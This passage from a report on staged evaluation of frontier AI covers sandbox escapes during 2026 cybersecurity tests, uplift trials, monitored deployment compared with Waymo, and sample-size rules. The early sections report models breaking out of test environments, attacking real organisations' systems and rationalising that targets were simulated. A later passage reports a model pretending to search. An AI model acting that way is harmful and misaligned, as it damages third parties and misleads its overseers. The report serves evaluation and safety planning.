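Bad results need less correction than good ones for the possibility that the model suspected a test. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat undesired behaviour as important evidence even when the model has written that it thinks everything is simulated. In their experiments, Mythos 5 frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. A developer who dismisses a violation because "the model knew it was a test" therefore needs to show that the model would have behaved differently if it had believed the situation was real.

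### When a test reaches the outside world

In 2026 several developers disclosed that models had reached real systems from tests that were supposed to be harmless. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three incidents, involving six runs, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By the end of September Anthropic had reported four such cases, and Meta had also disclosed a testing incident, according to Infosecurity Magazine.

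Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs during a July test by the UK government's AISI. AISI (2026) called it a serious incident, although it caused no real-world harm.

The models got out in different ways. OpenAI's models exploited a flaw in the barrier around them. At Anthropic, a misunderstanding with an outside testing company left an internet connection open, while the model's instructions said it had none. AISI had deliberately switched on internet access, which was its standard practice in such tests at the time but no longer is. A stronger barrier would have addressed the first case, but in the other two, someone also needed to question how the testers had set up the environment.

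Anthropic's six runs amount to about one in 23,500, but even a single run can do damage. The earliest incidents happened in April, and Anthropic didn't discover them until its review in July. The two affected organisations it could reach hadn't noticed them either. The evidence was in the logs, and Anthropic acknowledged that it and its partner could have reviewed them more thoroughly.

Claude's belief that everything was simulated also made these incidents worse, because it mistook real systems for part of the exercise and attacked them as it had been told to attack the fictional ones. When signs appeared that the targets were real, Opus 4.7 carried on, Mythos 5 reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation, and a newer research model stopped. Anthropic warns that three separate incidents are not a controlled comparison, so they are weak evidence that newer models are safer.

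A test plan therefore has to set conditions for the test environment as well as for the system. Before the first run, it should require:

- a check of every route from the environment to the internet, including any in a contractor's equipment
- an accurate instruction to the model about which systems it may touch
- live monitoring, with a named person who can stop the runs
- a rule that any sign of outside contact halts all similar tests until someone has explained it
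- a list of the people to notify if an outside system may be affected.

Anthropic applied something like the fourth condition when it stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day it found the first suspicious transcripts. AISI's general principle is that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. This matters most in tests of dangerous abilities, where testers have often switched off the model's safeguards, leaving the environment as the main barrier. Stricter isolation makes a test less realistic, because many customers will give their agents internet access. Anthropic has called for a broader discussion of how to weigh that realism against the danger.

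### Measuring uplift with people

Uplift studies directly measure what users manage to do with a model, which a simulation without people can't show. A novice may not know what to ask, or may follow a wrong answer that an expert would catch. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as a main term because the word doesn't specify a study's design or the quantity it estimates. A test plan has to specify both the design and the quantity, such as "the share of participants who finish the task within eight hours".

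*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends at least three test conditions. In the first, people work without AI but with web search and other common resources. In the second, the AI system does the task alone. In the third, people work with the system through the interface they would have in real use. The first provides the baseline, and comparing the third with the second shows whether people contribute anything or merely pass on the system's output.

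Their main measure is the uplift ratio:

U = performance with AI ÷ performance without AI

If 10 of 100 novices finish a task without AI and 25 of 100 finish it with AI, U is 25 ÷ 10, or 2.5. A U of 1 means the system made no difference. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which divides the performance of people with AI by that of people alone or the system alone, whichever is better. If the system alone finishes 40 of 100 attempts, the synergy ratio is 25 ÷ 40, or about 0.63. The system then does better without people, so an agent that works with little human help may be more worrying.

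U is easy to compare across tasks, but it doesn't show the absolute size of a change. An increase from 1 to 5 successes in 1,000 gives a U of 5, while an increase from 400 to 800 gives a U of only 2, even though it adds 400 successes rather than 4. A plan should therefore call for the underlying numbers as well.

If nobody succeeds without AI, the ratio's denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat the ratio as infinite and call this result a "novel-capability flag", which warrants the highest level of scrutiny because the system has enabled a task that was impossible without it. In a small study, though, the control group may have no successes by chance. If 6.6% of novices could do the task unaided, a control group of 10 would have no successes about half the time, and one success in the AI group would then make the ratio infinite. A plan that uses the flag should set a minimum size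 for the control group.

### Harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks

Researchers can't ask volunteers to build a weapon, so they use a proxy, a harmless task that calls for similar skills. They can't easily establish whether results on the proxy predict results on the dangerous task. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest scoring tasks on features such as complexity and the expertise and tools they require, then calculating how similar two tasks are. Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and see how closely the results match as similarity rises.

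Their worked example from biosecurity gives a proxy a similarity score, S, of 0.78. They then estimate the chance that it is a valid stand-in:

P = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−(0.75 + 1.59 × S)</sup>) = 0.88

The values 0.75 and 1.59 are assumptions for illustration, so the 88% is not a reliable estimate. With the same values, a proxy with no similarity to the dangerous task would still have a 68% chance of being valid. The example also sets a low standard for validity, a correlation of at least 0.25. A proxy that just meets it would account for only about 6% of the variation in results on the real task.

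Even with better numbers, the method requires researchers to measure uplift on the target task, which they can't safely do when the target is a weapon. They can test whether a proxy predicts results on less dangerous tasks, but they still have to judge whether the pattern holds for the most dangerous ones.

Results so far vary with the task and setting. Most of the results below come from a review by Vaccaro and colleagues, and the study of 57 novices comes from a comparison in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026).

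| Task | Participants | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Planning an attack on paper | 15 teams | 0.94 (not significant) |
| Written research tasks (OpenAI) | 100 | 1.15 (not significant) |
| Drafting an acquisition plan (Claude Opus 4) | Not given | 2.5 (significant) |
| Biology tasks on a computer | 57 novices | 4.16 |
| Laboratory work (Hong and colleagues) | 153 novices | 0.79 (not significant) |

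*Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against comparing such figures directly, because writing a plan is different from carrying it out. It also recommends reporting results separately for different kinds of user. A lone novice may gain information but still lack the hands-on skill to use it, while an organised group can pool skills and equipment. A state programme may gain little in relative terms, but even a small improvement could matter more there.

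Developers also run small trials before a launch, and these are easy to overinterpret. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan with either the developer's unreleased model or Kimi K3, an existing one. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, the sample was small, and one result was a large outlier. The developer nevertheless concluded that neither model gives novices material help. Comparing two models can show which one helps more, but showing that neither helps requires a group without AI and enough participants to detect an effect.

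### A trial with 153 novices

The trial by Hong and colleagues avoided several of these weaknesses. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience attended up to 39 four-hour sessions. They worked alone on five tasks that together served as a safer model of the laboratory work involved in making a virus. Researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 to use the internet without AI. The models ran without their safety filters. Everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being assigned to a group, and the staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each one came from. The trial had no AI-only condition, which would have made little sense because chatbots can't handle laboratory equipment.

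The main outcome, registered before the participants began, was completing three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed them, which gives the U of 0.79 in the table. That figure means little by itself, because two more successes in the AI group would have raised it to 1.18. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI greatly lowering or greatly raising the completion rate.

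The AI group did better on other measures. It had higher success rates on four of the five tasks, with the clearest difference in growing cells (68.8% compared with 55.3%). For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, more people in the AI group completed the step. In an analysis added afterwards, Hong and colleagues pooled the five tasks and estimated that AI raises success on a typical task by a factor of 1.42, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The models therefore probably helped a little, but almost certainly not fivefold, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of the smallest effect that should cause concern.

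So few people finished the trial that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, and they lowered the standard for success on one task after the trial ended. They did both before they knew which participants had used AI, so they couldn't have made these choices to favour one group.

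The setting also limits the conclusion. Participants received a working laboratory and the necessary materials, and they did the tasks separately instead of as one continuous project, so success would not have shown that a novice could do the whole job alone.

Hong and colleagues suggest that novices struggled to get good answers from the models or to recognise bad ones. People in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. A later analysis of the participants' conversations, *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), attributes more of the difficulty to the models. It reports that they frequently gave incorrect advice, and that 2026 models are more accurate. If the main obstacle had been poor lab skills, better chatbots might not have changed the outcome much. Since part of the obstacle was wrong advice, a developer can't use the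 2025 result to show that a current model is safe.

Repeating an eight-week trial for every new model would be impractical. Vaccaro and colleagues propose predicting uplift from question-set scores, using a formula fitted to earlier trials, and running new studies with people only as spot checks or when the prediction crosses a set threshold. But the formula needs many comparable trials, and few exist. For now, higher scores can help a developer decide when another trial is due, but can't replace it.

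## Monitored trials in real use

In a monitored real-world trial, people use the system for their own purposes, whereas volunteers in an uplift study work on a task that researchers chose, using equipment they provided. A mistake in a trial can harm someone's finances, health or privacy, but the team also sees requests that nobody thought to put in a test, and what people do with the answers. A trial differs from an ordinary launch because its plan limits scale and time, requires a record of outcomes, and gives someone a way to stop it.

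### Five forms of trial

The forms below run from least to most exposure. A plan may skip some of them.

| Form | What the team observes | Who bears the risk | Who consents | How it stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent running beside the existing process | The system's output, compared with what people decided and what happened | Almost nobody, apart from people whose data the system reads | The host organisation | The team cuts the data feed |
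| Use by the developer's staff | Finished work, broken rules, near misses | The company, and outsiders whom its systems can reach | Managers, and staff who may feel they can't refuse | The company withdraws access |
| Access for selected partners | Results on the partners' real tasks | Partners and their customers | Partners, by contract | The developer closes the accounts |
| A small share of users | Outcomes and complaints, compared with those of other users | Users and bystanders | Users, by accepting terms | The developer returns users to the old version |
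| General release with surveillance | Rare harms, new uses and misuse | The public | Users; the rest of the public has no say | The developer or a regulator restricts or withdraws the system |

Hospitals have some experience of silent running. *Safe And Scalable AI Deployment For Clinical Trials* (Anbil and Khot, 2026) describes a system that predicted how many emergency patients would need admission, while the team hid its predictions from staff who might have acted on them. The method suits predictions because the team can later compare them with what happened. It is less suitable for an agent, because once a programmer makes a different change from the one the agent proposed, the agent's next step no longer fits the code. Silent running therefore tests an agent's first steps better than it tests long tasks. It also can't show whether people would follow bad advice.

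Use by a developer's own staff is a trial in its own right, though the developer may think of it as part of development. The work is real, and an agent inside the company may have access to unreleased models, security systems or the software that monitors it. Outsiders can be hurt too, as Hugging Face was in July when OpenAI's models reached its systems from a test environment. If the only gate comes before public release, the system may already have had its most sensitive permissions for months. Internal use therefore needs its own gate, logs and stopping rule. Staff are also an unusual sample of users, because they know the model's weaknesses better than customers will and some may hesitate to report a fault that could delay a launch.

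Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, used the fourth form when it opened freeway rides in late 2025. According to FOX 11's *Driverless Waymo taxis begin operating on Los Angeles freeways*, only some riders had access at first, and the company planned to add more over time. A developer that picks its first users at random can compare them with everyone else, but if it picks enthusiasts, a good result may be due more to who the users are than to the product.

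Consent covers only some of the people a trial puts at risk. A rider can decline a driverless taxi, but a pedestrian crossing in front of it has not agreed to take part in the trial. The EU AI Act has consent rules for real-world tests of high-risk systems, but testers cannot get consent from everyone an AI agent might email or whose files it might open. Bystanders have to rely on limits to exposure and on someone being able to stop the trial.

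When Waymo finds a software fault, it can change the software on its own cars or keep them off the road. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall the copies, and without usage logs it can't count uses or see most failures. So any monitored trial of an open-weight model has to take place before publication, on servers the developer controls.

### What monitoring has to deliver

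*Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (Ee, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) compared the voluntary commitments leading AI developers made in July 2023 with established risk management practice. It listed monitoring after deployment and incident response among the gaps. Filling those two gaps takes at least four things, and the best evidence on each comes from road traffic.

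The team needs to count uses as well as incidents. In Los Angeles, accidents involving Waymo cars tripled in 2025 as the fleet grew, while the company's crash rate per million miles was falling, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). Someone who saw only the number of accidents would have concluded that the cars were getting worse. The US federal reporting system makes that mistake easy because it requires companies to report crashes but not miles, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). The IIHS, a research institute funded by car insurers, found 10 crashes involving Zoox cars that a driver would normally report to the police. It couldn't tell whether that record was good or terrible because Zoox hadn't published its mileage.

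For a general-purpose model, even choosing the unit for an incident rate is difficult. If the model can spend money in only a thousand of a million conversations, a rate calculated across all of them would make those thousand look safer than they are. A plan should count uses separately for each kind of permission.

The definition of an incident matters just as much. Until 2025, the federal system counted a scrape of a car's underside on a parking-lot entrance as a crash. The IIHS reviewed 736 crashes that happened on public roads with the automation engaged, and judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of them, about 160, to the police. For an AI agent, the plan has to specify whether an incident includes an attempt that a filter blocked, or a wrong answer that the user caught in time. Counting near misses gives earlier warning, provided the team keeps them separate from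 actual harm.

In California, autonomous vehicle companies must report collisions to the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within five days, according to the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026). When a police officer issues a notice that a driverless car has broken a traffic rule, the company has 72 hours to send it to the DMV, or 24 if the officer marks it for priority review.

Finally, a named person needs the power to suspend the trial without the sales department's agreement. A committee that meets monthly can't act quickly enough. The person should also be able to order smaller measures, such as withdrawing one tool or removing one group of users, because people hesitate to shut down the whole trial.

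### Why a quiet trial proves little

Monitoring records the incidents that somebody notices and reports. According to the IIHS, about half of all crashes by human drivers, and a third of those with injuries, are never reported to the police. Some drivers keep quiet to avoid higher insurance premiums. Driverless cars record far more of their own collisions, and their operators face penalties for failing to report them.

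Missing reports make human drivers look safer than they are, which biases comparisons against self-driving cars. With frontier AI systems, missing reports usually make the product look safer. Users won't report getting working instructions for a crime, and they may never notice a subtly wrong answer. Even a break-in can go unnoticed, as the intrusions during Anthropic's own tests showed.

If 20 serious incidents occur during a trial and each has a 10% chance of reaching the developer, the chance that the developer hears of none is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or about 12%. A trial with no reported incidents could therefore be safe, poorly monitored or lucky. The team can test the monitoring by inserting harmless fake violations into the logs. If the monitors catch 45 out of 50, the lack of reports is much stronger evidence of safety than if they catch five. However, this only tests for the kinds of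 failure that the team thought to plant.

A quiet trial also covers only the conditions in which it ran, and this was the problem that caught up with Waymo in 2026.

### Automated driving, from simulation to permit

Automated driving has the most complete sequence of test stages outside medicine. New United Nations rules require manufacturers to show that their cars are safe in simulation, on test tracks and in real-world trials, and to keep monitoring them in service. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the system must drive at least as well as a competent human driver, and the simulation tools must meet credibility criteria.

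Most of the judgement rests on a safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk. A safety case is easier to adapt to a new design than a fixed list of tests. But the manufacturer writes it, so the approving authority needs enough expertise to see what has been left out. After approval, manufacturers must report what Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* calls critical and significant occurrences.

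These rules do not yet bind manufacturers by themselves. They exist as two texts with the same technical content, under separate treaties:

- **The global technical regulation**, under a 1998 agreement. Countries including the United States and China, along with the EU, established it by consensus on 24 June 2026, as GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a final report on the development of the GTR* (2026) records. Each country then has to put it through its own rule-making, and NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country may decide it can't adopt the text if it gives written reasons.
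- **Draft UN Regulation 185**, under a 1958 agreement whose members recognise one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified members on 30 July. The regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't take effect before the end of January 2027.

Some national and regional rules are already binding. The EU's type-approval rules for automated driving (EUR-Lex) require manufacturers to report data from cars in use. In California, a company needs a permit for each of three steps: testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. In April, the California DMV announced rules that require the company to complete 50,000 miles at each testing step, or 500,000 for heavy trucks, and to submit a safety case (*New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*,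 2026).

Fifty thousand miles is enough to expose a car that stops for no reason or can't handle a roundabout, but too few to measure injury risk well. Waymo estimates that human drivers in the areas where it operates have about 3.91 injury crashes per million miles, or 0.2 in 50,000 miles. A car twice as dangerous would still have a 68% chance of finishing the stage without an injury crash. Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) cites research finding that it would take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes hundreds of billions, to prove safety on deaths and injuries. No company could drive that far before launch, so companies have to get much of the evidence on serious harm from cars already carrying passengers.

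California's reporting rules for self-driving cars weaken after deployment, when more people are exposed to the cars. Companies must report hard braking, a useful sign of near misses, during both testing steps but not after deployment. They report mileage monthly during testing and quarterly afterwards.

### Waymo in 2026

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. According to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus*, the company found that its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes (82% fewer) than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Waymo's cars haven't yet driven enough miles for the company to analyse deaths separately.

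Waymo has an interest in that result and chose the method, but it also publishes its data and assumptions. It raises the injury-crash rate for human drivers to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that drivers don't report. Without that correction, the reduction would still be about three-quarters on Waymo's figures to March 2026. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections were 96% lower, but front-to-rear injury crashes were only 48% lower.

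The IIHS independently reached a similar figure, with 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024. It found 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report overall, but 4% more in Austin, where it had only about 555,000 miles of data, according to Collision Repair Mag. Because the two analyses used different methods, the benefit on city streets is unlikely to be a result of how crashes were counted.

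Neither analysis covered freeways. Waymo's human comparison excludes them, and the company had no public freeway service during the years the IIHS studied. Freeway rides began in November 2025. In May 2026 the company paused them because its cars had driven into construction zones, and in June it recalled about 3,800 vehicles. It returned to freeways in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*.

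The fix didn't prevent further incidents. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. On 11 November, the DMV barred the company's driverless cars from California freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets too. Kelety (2026), in *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*, reports that the company is continuing freeway tests with trained specialists behind the wheel. Its city service continues unchanged.

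Waymo's 82% figure and the DMV's order are compatible. The figure covers injuries on city streets, and according to Waymo the construction-zone incidents on Route 101 involved no collisions or injuries. Monitoring only for injuries would have missed these incidents, even though road workers were a few metres from cars that shouldn't have been there. The DMV acted because there had been near misses and they had recurred after a repair.

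Waymo called the incidents largely isolated, according to Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, but the DMV saw a pattern. Waymo had paused the service itself in May and resumed it within about two months. The November restriction will last until Waymo satisfies the DMV that its corrections work. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the evidence must cover construction zones, emergency vehicles and other roadway situations, but gives no number of miles or error rate. Without a criterion set in advance, Waymo and the DMV may have to argue about how much evidence is enough.

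The way the DMV stopped the trial is worth copying. It changed one permit condition for one type of road, which in effect returned freeway driving to the stage with a human at the wheel. If its only option had been to suspend the whole fleet, it would have had to weigh the danger to road workers against the injuries the service appears to prevent in cities, and it might well have waited.

### Anthropic's limited release of Mythos

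No frontier model has gone through a sequence this complete. The nearest case is Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic made available to selected organisations instead of the public in April 2026. The programme, Project Glasswing, was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had similarly capable models.

It had several features of a trial. Anthropic gave access only to partners it chose, for a defined purpose. The model ran on servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled, so Anthropic could cut off a partner. Anthropic also reported results from real software, saying in its April announcement that the great majority of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched. A test on a simulated network could not have revealed that delay, because it doesn't involve the overworked maintainers who patch real software.

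Other features were missing or hard to see from outside. Anthropic does not appear to have published, before the partners began, a measurable result that would lead it to widen or end access. Without a count of attempts or hours of use, outsiders cannot convert the number of flaws found into a rate, or say how often the model did something it shouldn't. The release had no comparison group of similar organisations using an older model. No US regulator issues permits for frontier models, so none could have changed one condition of a permit, as the DMV did for Waymo.

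The choice of partners also limits the evidence. The main worry about Mythos was that attackers would misuse it, and the programme kept attackers out. That was a sensible protection, but it means the partners' good behaviour is almost no evidence of what would happen if anyone could use the model. Waymo's city miles were uninformative about freeway driving for the same reason.

Anthropic released the next versions, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November. Both are the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards on cybersecurity and biology and is open to the public, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos. The partners' experience helps to show what the model can do when skilled people use it. The general release is the first trial large enough to test whether Fable's safeguards hold up against millions of unvetted users.

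## Thresholds, sample sizes and stopping rules between stages

The specimen plan for Larch, the hypothetical agent that repairs code, requires that it not access a password in any of its 400 runs. Larch could meet that criterion and still open passwords occasionally. An agent that does so in one of every 500 tasks, on average, has about a 45% chance of completing 400 tasks without opening any. Before deciding how many users to let in, the parties need to know how high the failure rate could still be after a clean result.

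### How much a clean result shows

Suppose a system fails on a share p of tasks, and each run is independent of the others. The chance that n runs are all clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting that chance at 5% and solving for p gives the 95% upper bound on the failure rate:

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/n</sup> ≈ 3 ÷ n

If a system completes n test runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is about 3/n, an approximation statisticians call the rule of three. A system with a failure rate above this bound would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result. The bound is about 0.75% for Larch's 400 runs and 0.1% for 3,000. To get it down to 1 in 10,000, testers need about 30,000 clean runs.

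Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculated how often a system with a given failure rate would show no failures. The two smaller sample sizes below are those of existing public test sets.

| True failure rate | 520 runs | 2,100 runs | 10,000 runs | 100,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
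| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 0.0% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 36.8% |

Finding no failures in 520 prompts is therefore good evidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 100, but almost no evidence that it is below 1 in 10,000. Kaur suggests that developers publish the upper bound on the failure rate ("probably fewer than 1 in 174"), because "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts" sounds much stronger.

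The rule of three also assumes that testers notice every failure. If they catch only a share d of failures, the bound rises to 3 ÷ (n × d). If monitors catch 45 of 50 planted violations, 3,000 apparently clean runs give a bound of 0.11%, but if they catch only 5, the bound is 1%.

### One failure, and repeated tasks

Even one failure means a test needs many more runs. To show a failure rate below 5% with 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for testing control software trained by trial and error, requires 45 runs with no failures, 77 with one and 105 with two. In the stricter example above, one failure in 3,000 runs raises the 95% bound from 0.10% to 0.16%, and getting back to 0.10% takes about 4,750 runs in total, with no second failure.

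The plan has to choose between those two sample sizes beforehand. Suppose a developer intends to stop at 3,000 runs if there have been no failures, but to continue to 4,750 if there has been one. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 tasks then has two chances to pass, and its overall chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%.

Repeated runs of the same task provide less evidence than runs of new tasks, because a model that handles a task well once will probably do so again. If testers run 300 tasks ten times each, they have 3,000 runs but only 300 situations. The usual correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1) × ρ, where m is the number of repeats and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.5, the divisor is 5.5, so the 3,000 runs are equivalent to about 545 independent ones. If no run fails, the rule of three's upper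 bound on the failure rate then rises from 0.1% to about 0.55%. Kaur warns that using the reduced number in the rule of three gives only an approximation, and recommends a statistical model of the clustering where it matters.

Repeats are still useful for measuring how often a model fails on one particular task. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when each was sampled once, but gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when each was sampled 10,000 times. A plan should therefore specify the number of different tasks, the number of repeats, and whether the failure rate is per task or per run.

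### From a bound to a limit on exposure

The bound can also set the size of the next stage. If the failure rate is at most 3 ÷ n, then N real tasks should produce at most N × 3 ÷ n failures on average. A developer willing to risk at most B expected failures can therefore allow:

N = B × n ÷ 3

With B = 5 and 3,000 clean simulated runs, Larch's planned trial may cover 5,000 tasks, or 125 for each of its 40 programmers. Larch's 400 runs would allow only about 670 tasks, or 17 per programmer, even if they had all been clean. B depends on the harm, since five botched repairs may be tolerable when five leaked passwords are not. With B = 0.1, 3,000 clean runs would allow only 100 tasks.

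B is an average, so it doesn't cap the harm. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, there is a 38% chance of more than five failures in 5,000 tasks. A stopping rule that pauses the trial at the fifth failure limits the harm, provided the team detects each failure before many more tasks have run.

At the next gate, the trial's own results replace the simulated ones. The table keeps B at 5.

| Failures in 5,000 trial tasks | 95% upper bound | Tasks allowed in the next stage |
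|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% | About 8,300 |
| 1 | 0.09% | About 5,300 |
| 2 | 0.13% | About 4,000 |
| 3 | 0.16% | About 3,200 |

After one failure, the next stage is hardly larger than the last, and after two it should be smaller. This is slow for a developer that planned to go from 40 programmers to 4,000. The developer could add the 3,000 simulated runs to the total, but only if the simulation had predicted the trial well. After a trial with no failures, the larger total would allow about 13,300 tasks.

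The weakest assumption in this calculation is that simulated tasks resemble real ones. A test with no failures bounds the failure rate only on tasks like those tested. Kaur points out that it places no limit on failures in use without some reason to think real tasks are similar.

OpenAI has measured how large the gap can be under favourable conditions. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took real conversations with an earlier model, cut them off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. They then compared the rate of misbehaviour in these replies with the rate after release. Predictions were generally within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21. The team predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies the model would use the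 web browser as a calculator while appearing to search, and later found a rate of 35.2 per 100,000.

A cautious planner can divide the permitted exposure by the expected error. An error factor of five reduces the 5,000 tasks to 1,000, and a factor of 21 reduces them to about 240. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the test software and the live product, and estimate that without those differences the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. But they started from real conversations, and developers who write their own test tasks have less reason to expect errors that small.

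### Counting on past safe operation

*Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) presents another way to set exposure, designed for automated vehicles. It calculates a "confidence horizon", the amount of further operation allowed before the chance of any mishap reaches a chosen limit. The horizon depends on how long the system has run safely and how confident assessors were beforehand that it had no dangerous design fault.

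If the assessors started out about 92% confident and want a 95% chance of no further mishap, the system may run for another five times as long as it already has. With a fixed number of vehicles, two months without a mishap would justify another ten. If the number of vehicles grows steadily, a year without a mishap justifies only about another 17 months, because a larger fleet accumulates operating time faster. Starting confidence matters even more. If it is 50%, the system may run for only another fifth as long as it already has.

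The method suits a driverless crane in a factory better than a frontier model. It requires the system and its use to stay the same, and one mishap removes all the confidence gained. Few people would claim to be 92% sure that a frontier model has no dangerous fault. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes later extensions that carry evidence over from an old version if there is reason to think the new one is better. For frontier models there is often no such reason, since even a new scaffold can lower a safety score, as Gringras found.

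### Two errors with unequal costs

A gate can let through a system that is too dangerous or hold back one that is safe enough. Making the criterion stricter reduces the first error and increases the second, unless the testers also do more runs. Under each of the three rules below, a system that fails once in 1,000 tasks has a 5% chance of passing.

| Rule | Chance that a system failing once in 10,000 tasks passes |
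|---|---|
| No failures in 3,000 runs | 74% |
| At most 1 in 4,750 | 92% |
| At most 2 in 6,300 | 97% |

The first rule needs the smallest test, but it would hold back a system ten times better than required about a quarter of the time. Developers and regulators who want fewer false alarms without more false passes need a larger test.

The acceptable chance of a false pass depends on how harmful each kind of error would be. Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers releasing an unsafe model 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and who initially thinks the model is as likely to be unsafe as safe. The regulator should release it only if the evidence shifts the odds to 100 to 1 in favor of it being safe. If "unsafe" means one failure in 1,000 tasks and "safe" means half that rate, the regulator needs 9,204 runs without a failure, about three times as many as the 95% bound requires.

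In an uplift study, the more serious error is to miss a real increase in what people can do. A study's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size, if that effect exists. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend 95% power for the smallest effect that would cause concern, rather than the 80% that many researchers accept. They also advise against strict corrections for testing many outcomes, because these reduce false alarms but can hide a real danger.

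Developers need much more evidence to show that a new model is safer than the last one than to put a limit on its failure rate. A test of 520 prompts with no failures can show that a model's failure rate is below 1%. But if the old model fails 1% of the time and the new one half as often, a comparison with that many prompts has only a 22.6% chance of detecting the improvement (its statistical power). Kaur calculates that testers need about 3,679 prompts for each model to raise that chance to 80%.

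### Why "no significant difference" does not show safety

A small enough study will almost never find a significant difference, however dangerous the model is. An equivalence test reverses the burden of proof by requiring the team to state in advance the largest uplift it would accept, and to claim safety only if the whole plausible range for the uplift lies below that figure.

In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, the interval for the uplift ratio ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and the result was "not significant". The trial would have passed if the plan had set the limit at 5, because the whole interval is below 5, but it would have failed with a limit of 2. By the standard approximation, ruling out a doubling would take about 640 people per group instead of 77, assuming that AI truly makes no difference, about 6.6% finish unaided and the study has 95% power.

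The usual 5% significance threshold is also fragile. On the cell-growing task, the AI group's advantage narrowly missed it among all participants (p = 0.059) but met it among those who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions (p = 0.025). If a plan had treated "not significant" as a pass, the outcome would have depended on how the team handled people who dropped out.

### Looking at the results early

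Teams running a trial with people want to check the results as they come in, so that they can stop if the system is doing harm. Each check is another opportunity for a striking difference to appear by chance. According to *Sequential Analysis*, a chapter of an online statistics textbook, five evenly spaced checks at the 5% level raise the chance of a false finding to 14.2%, and 100 checks raise it to 37.4%. The chance of at least one false finding in five separate studies would be 23%, which is higher than for five checks in one trial because each of those checks includes the data from earlier ones.

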